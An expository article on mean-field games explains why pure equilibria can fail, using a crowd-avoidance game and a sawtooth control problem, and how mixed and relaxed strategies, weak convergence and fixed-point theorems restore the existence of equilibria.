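# Existence of mean-field equilibria in mixed and behavioural strategies: why pure equilibria fail and how fixed-point theorems restore existence

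## Games with a very large population and what counts as an equilibrium

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a population so large that no single member can affect the whole. Each member makes a choice, such as a route to work or a time to arrive at a meeting, and the result for that member depends on this choice and on the distribution of choices across the population. Researchers use these models for road traffic, moving crowds, epidemics, energy markets and finance, where tracking every interaction between individuals is impractical. An equilibrium is a distribution of behaviour that stays the same when every member responds to it as well as possible.

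Many of these games have no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same deterministic plan. If players may choose at random, an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a map from a suitable set to itself leaves some point unchanged.

Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, chose the name "mean field" by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the separate forces that many particles exert on one particle with a single average field.

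### From a finite game to a mean-field game

Start with N players and a finite list of actions, A. All players choose at the same moment, and nobody sees the others' choices beforehand. Write μ^N(a) for the fraction of the N players who choose action a. A player who chooses a receives the payoff u(a, μ^N). (Much of the literature speaks of costs, which players minimise; a change of sign turns one convention into the other.)

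*An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (Laurière, 2025) calls the two assumptions in this set-up homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that every player has the same payoff function u. Anonymity means that the others matter to a player only through the fractions, so it makes no difference which people are on the crowded road. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) describes a popular example in which players choose where on a beach to lay a towel. The payoff falls with the distance to an ice-cream stall and with the density of towels at the chosen spot.

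A Nash equilibrium of the N-player game is a choice of action for each player such that nobody gains by switching alone. Consider a player who plays a and could switch to b. The switch changes the action, and it also changes the fractions, because the share choosing a falls by 1/N and the share choosing b rises by 1/N. Equilibrium therefore requires

u(a, μ^N) ≥ u(b, μ^N with a weight of 1/N moved from a to b).

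When one player switches from a to b, 1/N of the population moves. If u is continuous in the fractions, the effect of this shift on the payoff disappears as N grows, leaving the condition u(a, μ) ≥ u(b, μ) for every action a that players use and every alternative b. Lacker (2018), in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, makes this step rigorous by averaging the inequality over all N players and then passing to the limit. Some authors leave out a player's own action and use the fractions among the other N − 1. This does not affect the limit, because the two ways of counting give distributions within 2/N of each other, as Cardaliaguet (2021) shows in *A short course on Mean field games*.

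Without continuity, a single player might not become negligible as N grows. For example, if everybody's payoff depended on the largest number that anyone in the population had chosen, one player could change everybody's payoff however many others there were.

The limit is the mean-field game, defined by an action set A and a payoff function u(a, μ). Here μ is the population distribution, or mean field, which gives the share of the population choosing each action. One representative player replaces the N players, takes μ as given, and does not change it by their own choice. The theory does not need to model infinitely many labelled players, so it avoids some delicate mathematics about infinitely many independent random choices. Laurière and colleagues consider this a main advantage over earlier models with a continuum of players.

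The mean-field game is usually easier to solve than the finite game, and under suitable conditions its equilibrium strategy gives an approximate equilibrium of the finite game when N is large. If all N players adopt this strategy, the most any one of them can gain by deviating goes to zero as N grows.

### Best responses and the two equilibrium conditions

The representative player may pick one action or may randomise. Let π(a) be the probability with which the player chooses a. The expected payoff against the population distribution μ is the average

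U(π, μ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) u(a, μ).

A best response to μ is any π that maximises this average. An average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged, and it equals that number only if all the weight falls on numbers of that size. So randomising never yields more than the best single action, and π is a best response exactly when every action with positive probability under π is optimal against μ.

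A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy π together with a population distribution μ that satisfy two conditions.

- Optimality: π is a best response to μ.
- Consistency: μ is the distribution that results when everyone uses π.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. Any strategy is consistent with the distribution it generates, and in a game with finitely many actions every distribution has a best response. Meeting both at once is difficult because changing π to make it optimal also changes the distribution against which it has to be optimal.

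In a game where everyone acts once, consistency takes a very simple form. If each member of an enormous population independently drives to work with probability 0.3, then 30 per cent of the population drives, so μ and π are the same list of numbers. Write BR(μ) for the set of all best responses to μ; the map that sends μ to BR(μ) is the best-response map. Putting μ in place of π in the optimality condition turns the two conditions into one:

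μ belongs to BR(μ).

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself, or to a set containing it. The equilibria of the game are therefore the fixed points of the best-response map, so an equilibrium exists exactly when this map has a fixed point. In *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write the same condition without mentioning strategies, requiring that every action that a positive share of the population uses maximise u(·, μ).

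A mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Laurière and colleagues take from earlier work, illustrates the equilibrium conditions. Players either cooperate (C) or defect (D). Cooperating yields 3μ(C) − μ(D) and defecting yields 4μ(C). The difference is μ(C) + μ(D) = 1, so defecting for certain is the only best response to any μ. Consistency then requires μ(D) = 1, and this is the only equilibrium. Everyone in it receives 0, although everyone would receive 3 if all cooperated. This outcome is still an equilibrium because no single player can gain by switching to cooperation.

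### Why the best response has to be a set

In the prisoner's dilemma there is one best response to each μ, but in other games there are often several. Suppose that people choose between two messaging apps, A and B, and that the payoff from an app is the share of the population using it. Let m be the share on A. If m is above one half, the only best response is to use A. If m is below one half, it is to use B. If m is exactly one half, the apps give the same payoff, so every strategy is a best response, including always A, always B, and A with probability 0.7.

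An ordinary function cannot represent this answer because it assigns only one output to each input. A set-valued map assigns a set of outputs instead. Here the set contains a single strategy when m differs from one half, and every strategy when m equals one half. A fixed point is a value of m that belongs to the set assigned to it. The three fixed points are everyone on A, everyone on B, and an even split.

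Keeping the whole set of best responses avoids losing equilibria, which can happen if a tie-breaking rule is used to make the map a function. If indifferent players had to choose A, for instance, the function would send an even split to "everyone on A". The even split would then no longer count as an equilibrium, even though no player in it can gain by changing. Two other equilibria would survive in this game, but a game whose only equilibrium involves a tie would be left with none. Any blend of two best responses is also a best response, so the whole set has no gaps, and the existence proofs depend on that.

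The even split looks precarious, because if a few per cent of the population moved to A, everyone else would want to follow. It is still an equilibrium, since the definition concerns only what one player could gain by moving alone, and one player cannot shift the share. An existence theorem guarantees that a self-consistent state exists, but leaves open how, or whether, players would reach it. Vyas and colleagues point out that some equilibria cannot be the end point of certain standard learning processes.

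### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A game that lasts for several periods, such as choosing between car and train for the trip to work on both Monday and Tuesday, gives players more ways to randomise. Each player has a state, such as a position or a level of wealth, which changes over time partly through the player's own actions. The population distribution is now a sequence, with one distribution for each period.

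A pure strategy specifies exactly one action for each situation, such as "drive on Monday and take the train on Tuesday". In a one-shot game, a pure strategy is a single action.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions or, in a dynamic game, over complete plans. The player draws from it once, at the start. For example, a player might toss a coin on Sunday night, then drive on both days if it lands heads and take the train on both days if it lands tails.

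A behavioural strategy is a rule that gives, at each time and state, a probability distribution over the actions available there. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to decide what to do is using one. In the literature on learning algorithms, a behavioural strategy is usually called a "policy".

If each person tosses a coin on Sunday to choose between driving and taking the train on both Monday and Tuesday, half the population drives each day. Daily traffic is the same if each person instead tosses a new coin every morning, but half the people then switch between the two days, whereas nobody switches with the Sunday coin. This difference matters if switching costs extra, for example because a weekly rail ticket is cheaper than two singles, but not if payoffs depend only on each day's traffic and each day's choice. A behavioural strategy can still reproduce the Sunday coin if the state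 on Tuesday records what the player did on Monday. The player then tosses a coin on Monday and repeats that choice on Tuesday. In a one-shot game, each player faces one situation and makes one draw, so mixed and behavioural strategies coincide.

The same two conditions define an equilibrium. Optimality now means that the strategy maximises the total payoff against the whole sequence of distributions. Consistency means that, when everyone uses the strategy, the distribution of states at every time is the one that players took as given. The conditions are harder to satisfy together than in a one-shot game, because the best choice on Monday depends on Tuesday's distribution, which depends on what everyone chose on Monday.

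One cannot tell from the population distribution μ whether anyone randomises. If 30 per cent of people drive, each person may drive with probability 0.3, or three in ten may always drive while the others never do. The two cases are the same for the representative player, since others affect the payoff only through μ. So a "mixed equilibrium" need not mean that people randomise, and in many games one can remove all randomness without changing μ.

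### Where the subject came from

The idea of treating a large population as a continuum came from economics, where Robert Aumann studied markets with a continuum of traders in the 1960s. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, used the same mathematical tools to extend Nash's existence theorem to nonatomic games, which have a continuum of players, none with positive weight. Schmeidler also proved that an equilibrium in pure strategies exists under a restriction on the payoffs, which amounts to anonymity when there are finitely many actions.

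Schmeidler's theorem is consistent with the claim that mean-field games often lack pure equilibria, because the two use "pure" in different senses. Schmeidler's players have labels, and players with different labels may take different actions, so an equilibrium in which half of them definitely drive and the other half definitely take the train is pure. A mean-field game describes the same outcome through one strategy that everyone shares, and that strategy has to be mixed. Andreu Mas-Colell later dropped the labels and worked directly with the distribution of actions, which is close to the formulation above. According to *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (2015), his existence result covers anonymous games with any compact metric action space, such as a finite list of actions or a closed interval.

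In 1988, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal extended large-population games to multiple periods with their anonymous sequential games, in which each player's characteristics change over time. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution of characteristics across the population evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) generalized the theorem to populations that face common random shocks.

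Two groups independently began the continuous-time theory in 2006. Lasry and Lions started from Nash equilibria of N-player games and derived the limiting equations as N goes to infinity. Huang, Malhamé and Caines came from control engineering and noted in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2006) that most earlier work on large populations had used static models. Their method, which they called Nash certainty equivalence, treats the population's behaviour over time as a fixed outside signal, computes the optimal control against that signal, and looks for a signal that the resulting controls reproduce. An equilibrium is then a fixed point of the composition of two maps, one from the population's path to the best response and the other from the response back to a path.

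These are the same two conditions, but most early continuous-time work assumed enough about the payoffs to make the optimal control unique, so the best response was an ordinary function rather than a set-valued map. Lacker (2014), in *Mean Field Games via Controlled Martingale Problems*, found only one earlier paper on mean-field games that allowed several optimal controls. Lacker let players randomise at every instant, described this as a form of mixed strategy, and returned to the set-valued fixed-point arguments that game theorists had used since Nash.

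## How pure best responses and pure equilibria fail

A pure equilibrium needs one deterministic plan that is a best response to the population distribution it creates when everyone follows it. In some games, such as one about avoiding crowds, each distribution has a pure best response, but no pure choice is optimal against the distribution it creates. In others, such as a control problem with a zigzag path, there is no pure best response because every deterministic plan can be improved on.

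### The crowd-avoidance game

Suppose each person in a large population chooses left (L) or right (R), and each person's payoff is minus the share of the population making the same choice. If a share m goes left, going left yields −m and going right yields −(1 − m).

| Share going left, m | Payoff from L | Payoff from R | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | R |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | R |
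| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | L, R or any mixture |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | L |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | L |

If everyone goes left, each person would do better on the right, and vice versa, so neither pure strategy is an equilibrium. An uneven split fails too. If a share m = 0.7 goes left, everyone strictly prefers the right, and if they all acted on that preference, m would be 0. The only share at which nobody can gain by switching is m = 0.5, which results when each person picks each side with probability one half.

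This can be drawn as a graph with m on the horizontal axis and the probability p that a best-responding player goes left on the vertical axis. The graph is flat at p = 1 when m is below 0.5 and at p = 0 when m is above 0.5. Consistency requires p = m, which is the diagonal of the unit square. The graph is above the diagonal when m is below 0.5 and below it when m is above 0.5, so it jumps across the diagonal without touching it. At m = 0.5, the pure best responses give only the points p = 0 and p = 1. Mixing them fills in the vertical segment between these points, which crosses the diagonal at p = 0.5.

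In the messaging-app game, the graph instead jumps upwards at one half and its two end points lie on the diagonal, so the game has pure equilibria.

With two actions and continuous payoffs, there is always a mixed equilibrium where the best response jumps. If neither pure strategy is an equilibrium, L is strictly better at m = 0 and R is strictly better at m = 1, so the payoffs must be equal at some m in between. Choosing L with that probability is an equilibrium. The probability need not be one half. If the left side is narrower, so that going left yields −2m, people are indifferent at m = 1/3.

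Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this game to show why a natural way of computing equilibria fails. The method starts with a guessed distribution, computes a best response to it, finds the distribution that response produces, and repeats. From any uneven start, the population swings between all left and all right forever. They also prove that, in games with finitely many states and actions, if a rule selects one optimal strategy for each distribution from a finite list, the map from each guess to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous. A map is not Lipschitz continuous when no fixed multiple of the change in the input bounds the change in the output. The standard convergence proof requires each step to shrink distances, so it applies only if the map is constant.

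Such games must have ties at some μ unless the crowd has no effect on the best choice. If the best response to every μ were unique, it would be deterministic, and there are only finitely many deterministic strategies. A continuous map from the connected set of distributions into a finite set is constant, so the best response would be the same for every μ. *Bench-MFG* (2026) uses this argument to explain why games with well-behaved best responses on finite spaces tend to be trivial. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, since defecting is optimal against any population.

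### A continuum of actions

Allowing intermediate actions sometimes restores a pure equilibrium. Suppose people choose a position a between 0 and 1, the average position is m, and the payoff is −(a − (1 − m))². The best response is a = 1 − m, the mirror image of the average around 1/2. It varies continuously with m and equals m at m = 1/2, so everyone choosing 1/2 is a pure equilibrium.

An example in *The Learning Approach to Games* (2025) has the same interval of actions, a continuous payoff and the same dislike of crowds, but no pure equilibrium. Apart from a term that the player cannot affect, the payoff is a² + a − 4ma. For any fixed m this is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is highest at an end of the interval, at a = 1 when m is below 1/2 and at a = 0 when m is above 1/2. If everyone chose 1/2, each person could gain 1/4 by moving to either end. In the only equilibrium, half the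 population chooses 0 and half chooses 1.

The two examples differ in how the payoff depends on the player's own action. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, show that a game with identical players has a pure equilibrium in which all act alike if the strategy set is compact and convex and the payoff is continuous and quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. Quasiconcave means that the strategies yielding at least any given payoff form a convex set, which on an interval is a set without gaps. The upward parabola is not quasiconcave, because both ends of the interval can give a higher payoff than the middle.

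### Identical players and named players

The crowd-avoidance game lacks a pure equilibrium only because identical players must act identically. With named players, as in Schmeidler's games, half can go left and half right. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, study the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and each prefers the less crowded one. The pure equilibria are exactly the splits that are as even as possible. With 101 players, 51 choose one option and 50 the other. No player gains by switching, because a player who leaves the group of 51 ends up in another group of 51, and a player who leaves the group of 50 ends up in a group of 52.

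Cheng and colleagues prove that any game with identical players and two strategies, L and R, has a pure equilibrium, though players may have to choose different strategies in it. Suppose everyone starts on R and players move to L one at a time for as long as the next mover strictly gains. When this stops, nobody left on R wants to move. Nobody on L wants to go back either, because the last mover strictly gained and all players on L are in the same position. With three or more strategies, there may be no pure equilibrium, even if players can choose differently.

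One argument for making the whole population share a strategy, as mean-field games do, is that nothing in the game determines which side a particular person takes. Kets and Voorneveld point out that sorting clashes with the common view that rational players in identical positions will reason and choose alike. If all commuters expect the others to take road A, nobody takes it, and the expectation is wrong. In the game with 101 players, sorting also leaves those on the busier side slightly worse off than the identical players on the other side. This inequality disappears in the limit, where each side holds exactly half the population, but the problem of who goes where remains. Mixing avoids that problem because everybody can use the same strategy.

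Randomising does not restore symmetry in every game. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game with identical players has an equilibrium in which all use the same strategy, possibly mixed. *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria* (Fey, 2011) gives an infinite game where this fails. Two players each name a number from 0 to 1, and both receive the larger number, except that both receive 0 if both name 1. It is an equilibrium for one player to name 1 and the other to name something lower, but there is no equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. If both name 1 with positive probability, either player does better by switching from 1 to a number just below it, which avoids the risk of a clash. If neither ever names 1, either does better by switching to 1. The payoff's discontinuity at a single point is enough to rule out a symmetric equilibrium in this game.

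Players also want to differ but have to act alike in games where they choose when to leave. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games with Optimal Stopping*, attribute the lack of a pure equilibrium there to crowd aversion.

### A control problem with no best control

In the crowd-avoidance game a pure best response to any given crowd always exists. The next example has none, and it involves no other players. A point starts at position x = 0 at time 0 and moves along a line until time 1. The player chooses its speed α(t), which may be any number from −1 to 1, and wants to minimise the cost

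∫₀¹ [ x(t)² + (1 − α(t)²)² ] dt.

The first term penalises being away from 0. The second is zero only when the point moves at full speed in either direction. The player cannot keep both terms at their minimum, but can come close by moving at full speed and turning back often.

Divide the interval into n equal parts. In each part, move at speed 1 for the first half and at speed −1 for the second half. The path is a sawtooth with n teeth, each of height 1/(2n). The speed penalty is zero throughout. Over half a tooth the position penalty is the integral of s² from 0 to 1/(2n), which is 1/(24n³), and there are 2n half-teeth, so the total cost is

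2n × 1/(24n³) = 1/(12n²).

The cost is about 0.083 with one tooth, 0.0008 with ten and 0.000008 with a hundred. It can be made as close to 0 as one likes, so its infimum, or greatest lower bound, is 0. No control achieves this, so every control can be improved on. A cost of 0 would require x(t) = 0 at every time, but then the speed would be 0 at almost every time and the speed penalty alone would be 1.

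The problem has smooth data. *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (2013) presents a version with x⁴ in place of x² as a classical example, due to Bolza, of smooth data leading to wildly oscillating solutions. The difficulty comes from the hump in the speed penalty between its minima at −1 and 1. The penalty is 0 at both of these speeds but 1 at their average, speed 0.

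As n grows, the sawtooth paths converge to the path that stays at 0, but their velocities do not converge. However large n is, the controls with n and 2n teeth have opposite velocities half of the time. If we instead compare controls by their average velocity over each fixed time interval, the sawtooth controls converge to the control that is 0 throughout. Their costs approach 0, however, while the limit control has cost 1. So the set of controls is compact only under the looser notion of convergence, and the cost is continuous only under the stricter one.

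As sawtooth paths become finer, their speeds approach an even mixture of 1 and −1 at each instant. *Variational Problems with Multiple Scales* observes this for a related problem. The limit can be represented by a relaxed control, which assigns a probability distribution over speeds to each instant. This relaxed control achieves cost 0, but no ordinary control represents the limit.

A best control can fail to exist here only because there are infinitely many times at which the speed can change. If the speed could change only at K fixed times, a control would be a finite list of numbers between −1 and 1, the cost would depend continuously on that list, and a best control would exist.

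The problem becomes a mean-field game if every member of a population faces it, with a cost that does not depend on μ. No distribution then has a pure best response, so there is no pure equilibrium. But if everyone follows the ten-tooth path, nobody can gain more than about 0.0008 by switching, so the consequences are milder than in the crowd-avoidance game, where each person can gain 1, the whole range of the payoff, if everyone goes left.

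### Objectives that reward randomising

Randomising cannot beat the best single action when the payoff is an average over actions, but some objectives are not averages. In *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Djete and Touzi (2026) let a player's criterion depend on the whole probability distribution of the player's own outcome, conditional on the starting state, and allow strategies to use an independent random draw.

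Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 to maximise the variance of the result. Choosing 1 with probability p gives a variance of p(1 − p), so both pure actions score 0 and a fair coin scores 1/4. The unique best response is therefore mixed, even with only two actions and no crowd.

Cui and Koeppl use an objective of this type deliberately. They add to the expected payoff a positive number η times the entropy, which rewards unpredictable choices. In the crowd-avoidance game the unique best response is then to go left with probability 1/(1 + e^((2m−1)/η)). Its graph no longer jumps but falls smoothly, steeply if η is small, and crosses the diagonal at 1/2. The steepest slope has size 1/(2η), so repeated best responses converge if η is above 1/2. A small η keeps the new objective close to the original one, but repeated best responses then fail to converge.

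An objective can also penalise randomising. Suppose a player in the crowd-avoidance game loses a further c·p(1 − p), with c positive, for going left with probability p. At m = 0.5 the two pure actions yield −0.5 and a fair coin yields −0.5 − c/4. The only best responses are now p = 0 and p = 1, so the vertical segment disappears and no shared strategy, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium. A population in which half always go left and half always go right would still be stable. It gives the same μ as one in which everyone tosses a coin, but its players avoid the penalty. *Risk-averse mean field games* (2023) proves existence under an assumption that favours randomised actions, and leaves open how to treat objectives that penalise them.

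### What a fixed-point argument needs

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a nonempty, convex, compact set in finite-dimensional space to itself maps some point to itself. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. For the interval from 0 to 1, the theorem implies that the function's graph, which runs continuously from the left side of the unit square to the right side, must meet the diagonal.

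None of the conditions can be dropped. Swapping the two points of a two-point set is continuous and has no fixed point, but the set is not convex. Halving every number in (0, 1] is continuous and has no fixed point, but the set is not compact because 0 is missing. A function from [0, 1] to itself can have no fixed point if its graph jumps over the diagonal, but then it is not continuous.

With pure strategies only, the best response in the crowd-avoidance game is R when everyone plays L and L when everyone plays R, so it has no fixed point. Allowing any share of players from 0 to 1 to choose L makes the set convex, but the best response then jumps. Including the mixtures at the jump closes the graph, but the best response there is a set, and Brouwer's theorem covers only single-valued functions.

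In the sawtooth problem, the set of controls is already convex, since the average of two speeds between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1. But none of the notions of convergence above makes both the controls compact and the cost continuous, so a minimum need not exist, and there is no best-response map for a fixed-point theorem to apply to.

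## Replacing actions by probability distributions

In the crowd-avoidance game, mixtures filled the jump in the best response. In the sawtooth problem, no notion of convergence made both the set of controls compact and the cost continuous. Replacing the action set A by P(A), the set of all probability distributions on A, addresses both difficulties. P(A) is always convex, and if A is compact, then P(A) is also compact under a notion of convergence that keeps many payoffs continuous.

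### Mixing and averaging

Let π and ρ be two distributions on A, and let t be a number between 0 and 1. The mixture tπ + (1 − t)ρ gives each set B of actions the probability tπ(B) + (1 − t)ρ(B). One can draw from it by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability t, then drawing from π after heads and from ρ after tails. The mixture is again a probability distribution, so P(A) is convex, even when the actions themselves cannot be averaged, as with travelling by car or by train.

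Each action a corresponds to the point mass δ_a in P(A), which puts probability 1 on a. With two actions, P(A) is a line segment with the point masses at its ends, and with three it is a triangle with them at its corners. Pure strategies therefore remain available, and randomising only adds the points between them.

If A is the interval [0, 1], averaging the actions 0 and 1 gives the action 1/2, while mixing them evenly gives a probability distribution that never selects 1/2. The two can have different payoffs. In the game with payoff a² + a − 4am, when the population's average action m is 1/2, the action 1/2 yields −1/4 and the even mixture yields 0.

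### Weak convergence

A sequence of distributions μ_n converges weakly to μ if, for every bounded continuous function f on A, the average of f under μ_n converges to its average under μ. When A is finite, this means that the probability of each action converges.

Take A = [0, 1] and let μ_n be the uniform distribution on the grid points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The average of f under μ_n is

(1/n) [ f(1/n) + f(2/n) + … + f(1) ],

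which is a Riemann sum and converges to the integral of f from 0 to 1. For f(x) = x² the average is (n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n²), or 0.385 with ten grid points and 0.338 with a hundred, and the limit is 1/3. So μ_n converges weakly to the uniform distribution on the whole interval.

The probability of a set under μ_n need not converge to its probability under the limit. Every grid point is rational, so the rationals have probability 1 under each μ_n, but they have probability 0 under the limit. Lacker gives the general rule that a set's probability converges to its probability under the limit if the limit distribution puts no mass on the set's boundary. The interval [0, 1/2] meets this condition because its only boundary point within A is 1/2, which has probability 0 under the uniform distribution.

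Convergence in total variation is stricter because it requires the probabilities of all sets to converge uniformly. In total variation, the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on stay at the maximum distance from one another, so no subsequence converges and P(A) is not compact. Under weak convergence, the same point masses converge to the point mass at 0, because f(1/n) tends to f(0) for every continuous f.

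On a compact space, weak convergence is the same as convergence in the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The point mass at 1/n is at distance 1/n from the point mass at 0. The uniform distribution on the n grid points 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 is at distance 1/(2n) from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], since spreading the mass at each grid point evenly over the interval of length 1/n to its left moves it by 1/(2n) on average.

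### Prokhorov's theorem and compactness

A family of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, there is a single compact set K that has probability at least 1 − ε under every member of the family. Tightness prevents mass from escaping. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 16. Prokhorov's theorem*, states the theorem in two parts:

- On any metric space, every sequence in a tight family has a subsequence that converges weakly to a probability distribution.
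- On a complete and separable metric space, such as the real line, only tight families have this property.

If A is compact, K can be A itself, so every family of probability measures on A is tight. Every sequence in P(A) then has a subsequence that converges to a member of P(A), so P(A) is compact.

*Compactify no more?*, a short note on the theorem, starts with an easy case in which every distribution is supported on 100 points. Such a distribution is described by 100 positions in A and 100 weights between 0 and 1. Positions and weights both range over compact sets, so any sequence of these distributions has a subsequence along which all 200 converge.

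For general distributions, the averages of continuous functions replace the positions and weights. On a compact metric space, there is a countable list f₁, f₂, … of continuous functions that uniformly approximates every continuous function as closely as desired. The averages of f₁ along the sequence are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence. The averages of f₂ converge along a further subsequence, and so on. Taking the kth term of the kth subsequence for each k gives a single subsequence along which the averages of every function in the list converge, and by approximation so do those of every continuous f. The limiting averages depend linearly on f, are nonnegative when f is, and equal 1 when f is the constant 1. By the Riesz representation theorem, they are the averages under some probability distribution, which is the limit of the subsequence.

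The machine-checked proof documented in *Prokhorov theorem* obtains the limit from the same theorem and does not need a metric on A. Glicksberg had already worked at this level of generality in *A further generalization of the Kakutani fixed point theorem* (1952), where he treated mixed strategies as elements of the dual of the space of continuous functions. That dual consists of signed measures, which may take negative values. It is a vector space, so it contains the sums and differences that the fixed-point theorem requires, and P(A) is a compact convex subset of it.

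A must be compact. On the interval (0, 1], for example, the point masses at 1/n have no limit, because their mass moves toward 0, which is not in the interval.

### Linearity in the player's own distribution

With infinitely many actions the expected payoff is an integral,

U(π, μ) = ∫ u(a, μ) π(da).

For a fixed population distribution μ it is linear in π, which means that

U(tπ + (1 − t)ρ, μ) = t U(π, μ) + (1 − t) U(ρ, μ).

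The average of a payoff u over a probability distribution π on actions is linear in π, and hence quasiconcave, however irregular u is as a function of a. For example, the payoff a² + a − 4am is not quasiconcave in a, but its average is quasiconcave in π.

If A is compact and u(·, μ) is continuous, the set A*(μ) of actions with the highest payoff is nonempty. As with finitely many actions, π is a best response exactly when it puts all its weight on optimal actions, that is, when π(A*(μ)) = 1. The set of best responses is therefore P(A*(μ)).

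This set has the properties the fixed-point theorem requires. It is nonempty because A*(μ) is, and it is convex because mixing two distributions on A*(μ) gives another. It is compact by the same argument as for P(A), since A*(μ) is a closed subset of a compact set.

For finite games, *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) states the same result, that the optimal mixed strategies are the convex combinations of the optimal pure ones. With infinitely many actions, finite combinations are not enough. If every action in [0, 1] is equally good, the uniform distribution is a best response, but it is not a finite combination of point masses. It belongs to the set of optimal mixed strategies as the limit of uniform distributions on finer and finer grids.

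The payoff is linear in π only when μ is fixed. In the crowd-avoidance game, a player who goes left with probability p when a share m of the population goes left receives −pm − (1 − p)(1 − m), which is linear in p. If the whole population changed p together, the payoff would be −p² − (1 − p)², which is quadratic. One player's choice does not change m, so the best response maximizes the linear payoff.

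### Joint continuity of the payoff

Existence proofs usually assume that u is jointly continuous, meaning that u(a_n, μ_n) converges to u(a, μ) whenever a_n converges to a and μ_n converges weakly to μ. Continuity in each argument separately is weaker. Let A = [0, 1], let m be the mean of μ, and let u(a, μ) = am/(a² + m²), with value 0 when a and m are both 0. This function is continuous in a for fixed μ and in μ for fixed a. But if a player and everyone else choose 1/n, the player's payoff is 1/2 for every n, while the payoff when all of them choose the limit action 0 is 0.

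If u is continuous in (a, μ), then U is continuous in (π, μ). Since A and P(A) are compact, u is uniformly continuous, so if μ_n converges weakly to μ, the largest difference between u(a, μ_n) and u(a, μ) over all actions a tends to 0. If π_n also converges weakly to π, then U(π_n, μ_n) differs from U(π_n, μ) by at most that amount, and U(π_n, μ) converges to U(π, μ) by the definition of weak convergence. Therefore, if each π_n is a best response to μ_n, π is a best response to μ.

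Many payoffs satisfy the assumption. Lacker shows that it holds for u(a, μ) = ∫ f(a, y) μ(dy), the average of f(a, y) over the other players' actions y, when f is continuous and A is compact.

A payoff that depends on the mass at a single point is a simple case where the assumption fails. Suppose people choose positions in [0, 1] and dislike sharing exactly the same spot, so that u(a, μ) = −μ({a}). If everyone else stands at 1/n, a player at 0 is alone and receives 0. As n grows, the population's distribution converges weakly to the point mass at 0, where the same player receives −1, so the payoff is not continuous in μ.

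Measuring crowding over a neighbourhood removes the jump. A person at distance d can count as 1 − d/h if d < h, and as 0 otherwise. Then, when everyone else stands at 1/n, the crowding at 0 is 1 − 1/(nh) for n > 1/h, which converges to 1, the value when everyone stands at 0. A finite action set needs no smoothing because the mass at each action is already continuous in the distribution, so the crowd-avoidance game with two sides satisfies the assumption.

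A payoff that depends on rank, meaning the share of the population at or below a, is an intermediate case. It is discontinuous at the point mass at 0, for the same reason as before, but continuous at any distribution without point masses. For example, under the grid distributions the share at or below a differs from a by less than 1/n.

### A distribution for each player or each state

In many games a single distribution is not enough, because players with different labels, or the same player in different states, may choose differently. We then use a profile φ, which assigns a distribution φ(t) on A to each t in a set T. T is the set of players in games with named players, and can be the set of states in dynamic games. The map φ must be measurable, meaning regular enough for integrals over T to make sense. Profiles form a convex set, because mixing two of them at each t gives another profile.

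If T is finite, a profile is a finite list of distributions. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this fact for a game with N agents and finitely many states. Its strategy space is a product of finitely many copies of P(A), and is convex and compact because P(A) is.

If T is infinite, requiring φ_n(t) to converge for every t is too strict. Suppose the players are the points of [0, 1], and φ_n divides this interval into 2n equal parts, sending players in the odd-numbered parts left and the rest right. As n grows, most players keep switching sides, and every subsequence fails to converge for a positive share of them. But in any fixed interval of players, the share going left tends to one half.

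The weak topology on profiles captures this limit. Let λ measure the share of players in each part of T. Otsuka, in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (2025), gives the definition in terms of test functions c(t, a) that are bounded, measurable in t and continuous in a. A sequence φ_n converges to φ if, for every such c,

∫ [ ∫ c(t, a) φ_n(t, da) ] λ(dt) converges to ∫ [ ∫ c(t, a) φ(t, da) ] λ(dt).

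In the example, the alternating profiles converge to the profile in which every player tosses a fair coin. More generally, every mixed profile is a weak limit of pure ones, so the set of pure profiles is not closed. *Optimal Control of Continuity Equations* (2015) contains this result for profiles over a region of space. If t is time and a is speed, the same construction gives the relaxed controls that solve the sawtooth problem.

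The set of profiles is compact when A is compact. For T = [0, 1], each profile φ and λ together define a joint distribution of players and actions, in which t is drawn from λ and then a from φ(t). *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology* (2025) describes the weak topology as weak convergence of joint distributions with a fixed marginal on T. These distributions belong to P(T × A), which is compact, so every sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. The limit still has λ as the distribution of players, so it can be split into λ and a distribution of actions for each player, which gives a profile.

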